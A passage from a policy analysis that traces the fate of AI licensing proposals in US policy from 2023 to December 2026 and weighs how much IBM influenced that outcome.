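Blumenthal was skeptical of both sides' institutions. He said that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, and his examples included the FDA, which was Marcus's example, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was one of Welch's. His warning about money and expertise applies to both new and existing agencies, since a new agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts and compete with the same salaries at AI companies.

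Europe offers a rough comparison. The AI Office, a new central body, began using its powers within weeks of receiving them. By March 2026, only eight EU countries had reported setting up the single contact point for their regulators, which the AI Act had required by August 2025. This suggests that relying on many existing authorities can also be slow, although the AI Office and the national regulators have different jobs. Even the AI Office had trouble getting the information it needed. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

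California faces a similar problem with a law that requires disclosure but not licensing. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out that law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

Hawley's proposed private right of action would avoid the problem of agencies. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, and he wanted to allow class actions too. Juries and judges are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, and Hawley thought the threat of a huge judgment would make companies careful. Altman seemed surprised and said he thought people could already sue. Marcus objected that the plan would make lawyers rich, that cases can take a decade or more, and that existing law has no good way to handle wholesale misinformation, where the harm is spread over millions of false statements.

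Lawsuits would work best for the rejected loan applicant, who has a definite loss and a bank to sue, but only if someone tells the applicant that AI was involved. A fraud victim would have a harder time, because the criminal may be impossible to find and the developer can say it took reasonable care. The threat of a lawsuit might still encourage caution about the disasters that Altman wanted licenses to prevent, but no company could pay for the damage afterwards.

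## What became of licensing in US policy, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, no US law required a license for an AI model. Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023 but lost its best-known advocate in 2025. The idea returned in 2026, after models became good enough at finding security flaws to alarm the White House. IBM argued against licensing in 2023 and later welcomed the Trump administration's order declining to establish it. But for most of the decisions in this period, other causes are better documented than IBM's influence.

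### A divided industry in 2023

Microsoft took Altman's side within two weeks of the hearing. Its president, Brad Smith, called for a new agency and a licensing system for pre-trained models, according to Tech Brew's *AI industry split over OpenAI’s call for regulation*. Microsoft's support added political weight, but it was not very independent because Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner.

Other executives disagreed with Altman, with each other, or with the idea of new rules. Arijit Sengupta, who ran the AI company Aible, thought OpenAI and IBM were both using regulation to "close the door behind you." That criticism was unfair to Montgomery, who had not asked for licenses. Gil Perry of the startup D-ID wanted more regulation but preferred something like a scoring system to licensing, because he thought Altman would be the first to get a license. Clara Shih of Salesforce favored "risk-based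 regulatory frameworks," which is close to IBM's position. CF Su of Hyperscience, a document-processing company, told Tech Brew that Congress would find it very difficult to work with such a divided industry.

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework under which an independent oversight body would license advanced general-purpose models and models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. IBM wanted impact assessments for high-risk uses instead of licensing, and Krishna published his case against licensing the same month. Smith told Congress that he supported licensing by an independent government body, and Microsoft was still referring reporters to that testimony in November, according to Stars and Stripes. Congress never enacted the framework.

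President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. It asked developers of certain powerful models to test them and report to the government, but it did not require them to get a license. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still sent Biden a letter of concern, signed by the heads of several AI startups. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said that reporting to the government would probably make new technology slower and more expensive to develop. These critics went further than IBM, which opposed a licensing agency but wanted the law to require disclosure.

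On December 5, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. It gave IBM the allies that Montgomery had lacked at the hearing, including Dell, Sony, Intel, AMD and several universities and startups. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic already had their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* that Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs team, accused the other side of "a classic regulatory capture approach of trying to raise fears about open-source innovation." Padilla compared this approach to Microsoft's old opposition to open-source rivals of Windows and Office. IBM had backed the open-source system Linux since the 1990s, so the dispute over AI partly continued an older commercial rivalry.

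### State laws and Altman's reversal, 2024 and 2025

California came close to passing a strict law on frontier models in 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, would have made developers assess their models' risks, adopt safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. This was not a licensing regime, because developers would have judged the risks themselves and could have released models without the board's approval.

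Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objection resembled Montgomery's position, but this is weak evidence of IBM's influence because the EU had made the same distinction familiar well before the veto.

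According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and none of these laws requires a license.

In May 2023, Altman told senators that a licensing agency was the first reform he would make. On May 8, 2025, he publicly changed his position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead in the technology. The two statements are hard to reconcile, even though he had wanted licenses only for future systems, because models had since become much more capable and those systems were closer.

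President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and a few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, describes a dramatic political shift since OpenAI's 2023 campaign for licensing and says the federal government now actively opposes state rules on frontier AI.

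IBM moved in the same direction. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had promoted a moratorium on state AI laws, and in an October 2025 interview, Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, Krishna said he was sorry that Congress had rejected it. He said IBM had advocated federal legislation, but when Axios asked which rules the federal government should impose, he named existing laws, such as those on mail fraud and consumer financial protection. He did not mention the new duties on high-risk uses that Montgomery had asked Congress for in 2023, though he may still have wanted them.

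### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public use because of its ability to find security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. The White House then considered an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett floated an approval process like the FDA's, which Marcus had proposed three years earlier.

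Krishna did not reject such reviews. While the government was scrutinizing models from Google and Microsoft for security risks, he told Fox Business in *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* that it would serve everybody well if officials made their judgment "within a few days or a few weeks." He objected to the prospect of a "bloated bureaucracy" and repeated the argument for regulating uses, noting that bank regulators had never treated AI as a different technology.

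Krishna's acceptance of a security review was a concession, because such a review examines a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, and precision regulation as Montgomery presented it did not provide for that. He did not say whether the government should be able to refuse a release. That power would make the review a fast license rather than only a test.

Trump was due to sign the order in late May, with technology executives beside him, but called it off hours beforehand. He told reporters the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk had spoken with him between the previous evening and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. The testing program in that version was already voluntary, but companies might have had to share a model up to 90 days before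 release.

The version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days and kept testing voluntary. It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cybersecurity and for deciding which ones count as a "covered frontier model." Altman had preferred this kind of capability threshold in 2023, but crossing this one does not require a company to get a license. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for this language, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

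The clause states only that one section of one order gives officials no authority to create a license. Congress could still create one, and a president could sign a different order.

Krishna endorsed the order the next day, according to Axios' *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026). The order was consistent with his earlier comments about quick reviews, and it could not be used to create the licensing he had opposed since 2023. IBM had nonetheless come to support a federal program for testing general-purpose models regardless of their use.

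### Congress and the voluntary accord

The Hugging Face break-in in July revived the argument for stronger powers. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearing, pressed for a vote on a newer bill to create a federal program that would assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

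Three other senators were negotiating a bill with more direct powers: Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Deccan Chronicle reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

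The draft still would not have created a licensing regime, because the government would have had to act to stop a model, as under the EU AI Act. It would also have overridden state AI laws, as IBM had requested in 2023, though IBM had wanted that done as part of a law on high-risk uses.

The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had little support from the other leaders they needed. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signaled that the House would do nothing before the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also described his opposition as a central reason for the failure to agree. Congress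 also did not pass another bill, which would have given the government access to models 45 days before release.

At the end of September, Trump announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM was not among the six. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review their progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

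The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

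Lawyers have started to test Hawley's 2023 alternative of letting people sue. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, brought under an existing California law on computer access. If the suit succeeds, it will support Krishna's view that old laws can cover new harms. Anthropic was less certain, and told prospective investors that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots.

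Anthropic also proposed its own bill in October. It would let the government block a model found to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). This is a high bar, because a regulator would need evidence that the harm was imminent, and tests of a new model may give only reason for concern.

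### The three proposals of December 2026

By December 4, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so all three conflict with IBM's 2023 position on preemption. They also conflict with its preference for leaving AI to the agencies that already oversee each industry.

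Only the MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would carry out the checks. This is close to the system Altman described to Kennedy, which also included outside experts.

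Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The text of the June order contradicts this, but they may be right about what happens in practice. A company that wants government contracts has reason not to release a model over officials' objections, and Anthropic knew how damaging a quarrel could be, since the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. A voluntary review could then work much like a license, but without a legal standard for the company to meet or a formal decision it could appeal.

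The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original version in July with support from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, called it a "risk-based framework." That sounds like IBM's language, but the bill regulates model development as well as deployment. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

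The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the strongest proposal, although it is not based on a general approval requirement. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, which could help prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, which seems stricter than the liability Krishna had proposed.

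Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The delay partly supports Montgomery's warning that a new regulator would take time to build. The bill also shows how to reduce that problem, by giving an existing official a few urgent powers while the rest of the system is set up.

Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the prospects for all three. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, Trump can veto whatever passes, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

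### IBM's influence on the outcome

IBM got much of what it wanted on licensing, but the evidence that IBM caused this is weak. The June order is the easiest case to check, because Axios reported who shaped it. Sacks and Baasch pushed for the licensing clause, and Sacks secured the shorter testing period. Zuckerberg and Musk spoke with Trump just before he dropped the earlier version. Axios does not mention IBM in either account, and Krishna publicly endorsed the order after Trump had signed it.

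IBM had access to people in power. Its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, directed the National Economic Council in Trump's first term, and Baasch was deputy director of the same council in 2026. Krishna told Axios that he spoke with Cohn almost daily and had learned from him to "always engage" with Washington. IBM could have lobbied for the clause through such contacts, but the clause is easy to explain without any lobbying by IBM. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation," and Sacks had his own reasons to oppose a license.

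Deadlock in Congress explains the failure of licensing better than IBM's influence does, because most proposals fail in a deadlocked Congress whoever supports them. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor the federal rules on high-risk uses that IBM asked for, and it rejected the moratorium on state laws that Krishna favored. A company strong enough to stop licensing in Congress would probably have won something else there too. The change of administration does not explain why licensing failed before 2025, since Biden was president for the first 20 months after the hearing.

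IBM may have contributed to the deadlock by helping to divide the industry. If all three witnesses had asked for licenses in May 2023, senators could have presented the idea as a consensus. The AI Alliance then made the division more visible. But Andreessen Horowitz and others were campaigning against far milder rules before the Alliance existed. Meta also had its own reasons to defend open models, and its chief executive could call the president. Without IBM, the lobby for open models would have been somewhat smaller but still powerful.

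OpenAI's change of position probably did more damage to licensing than anything IBM said. Licensing lost the advocate senators had quoted most eagerly, and opponents could now say that even Altman no longer wanted a license. There is little sign that IBM persuaded Altman, since his reason in 2025 was America's lead in AI, whereas Krishna had mainly warned about regulatory capture and harm to open innovation.

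Montgomery's testimony had no visible effect on Blumenthal and Hawley, the two senators best placed to act on it. Four months after hearing her argue against a new agency in May 2023, they proposed licensing by an independent body.
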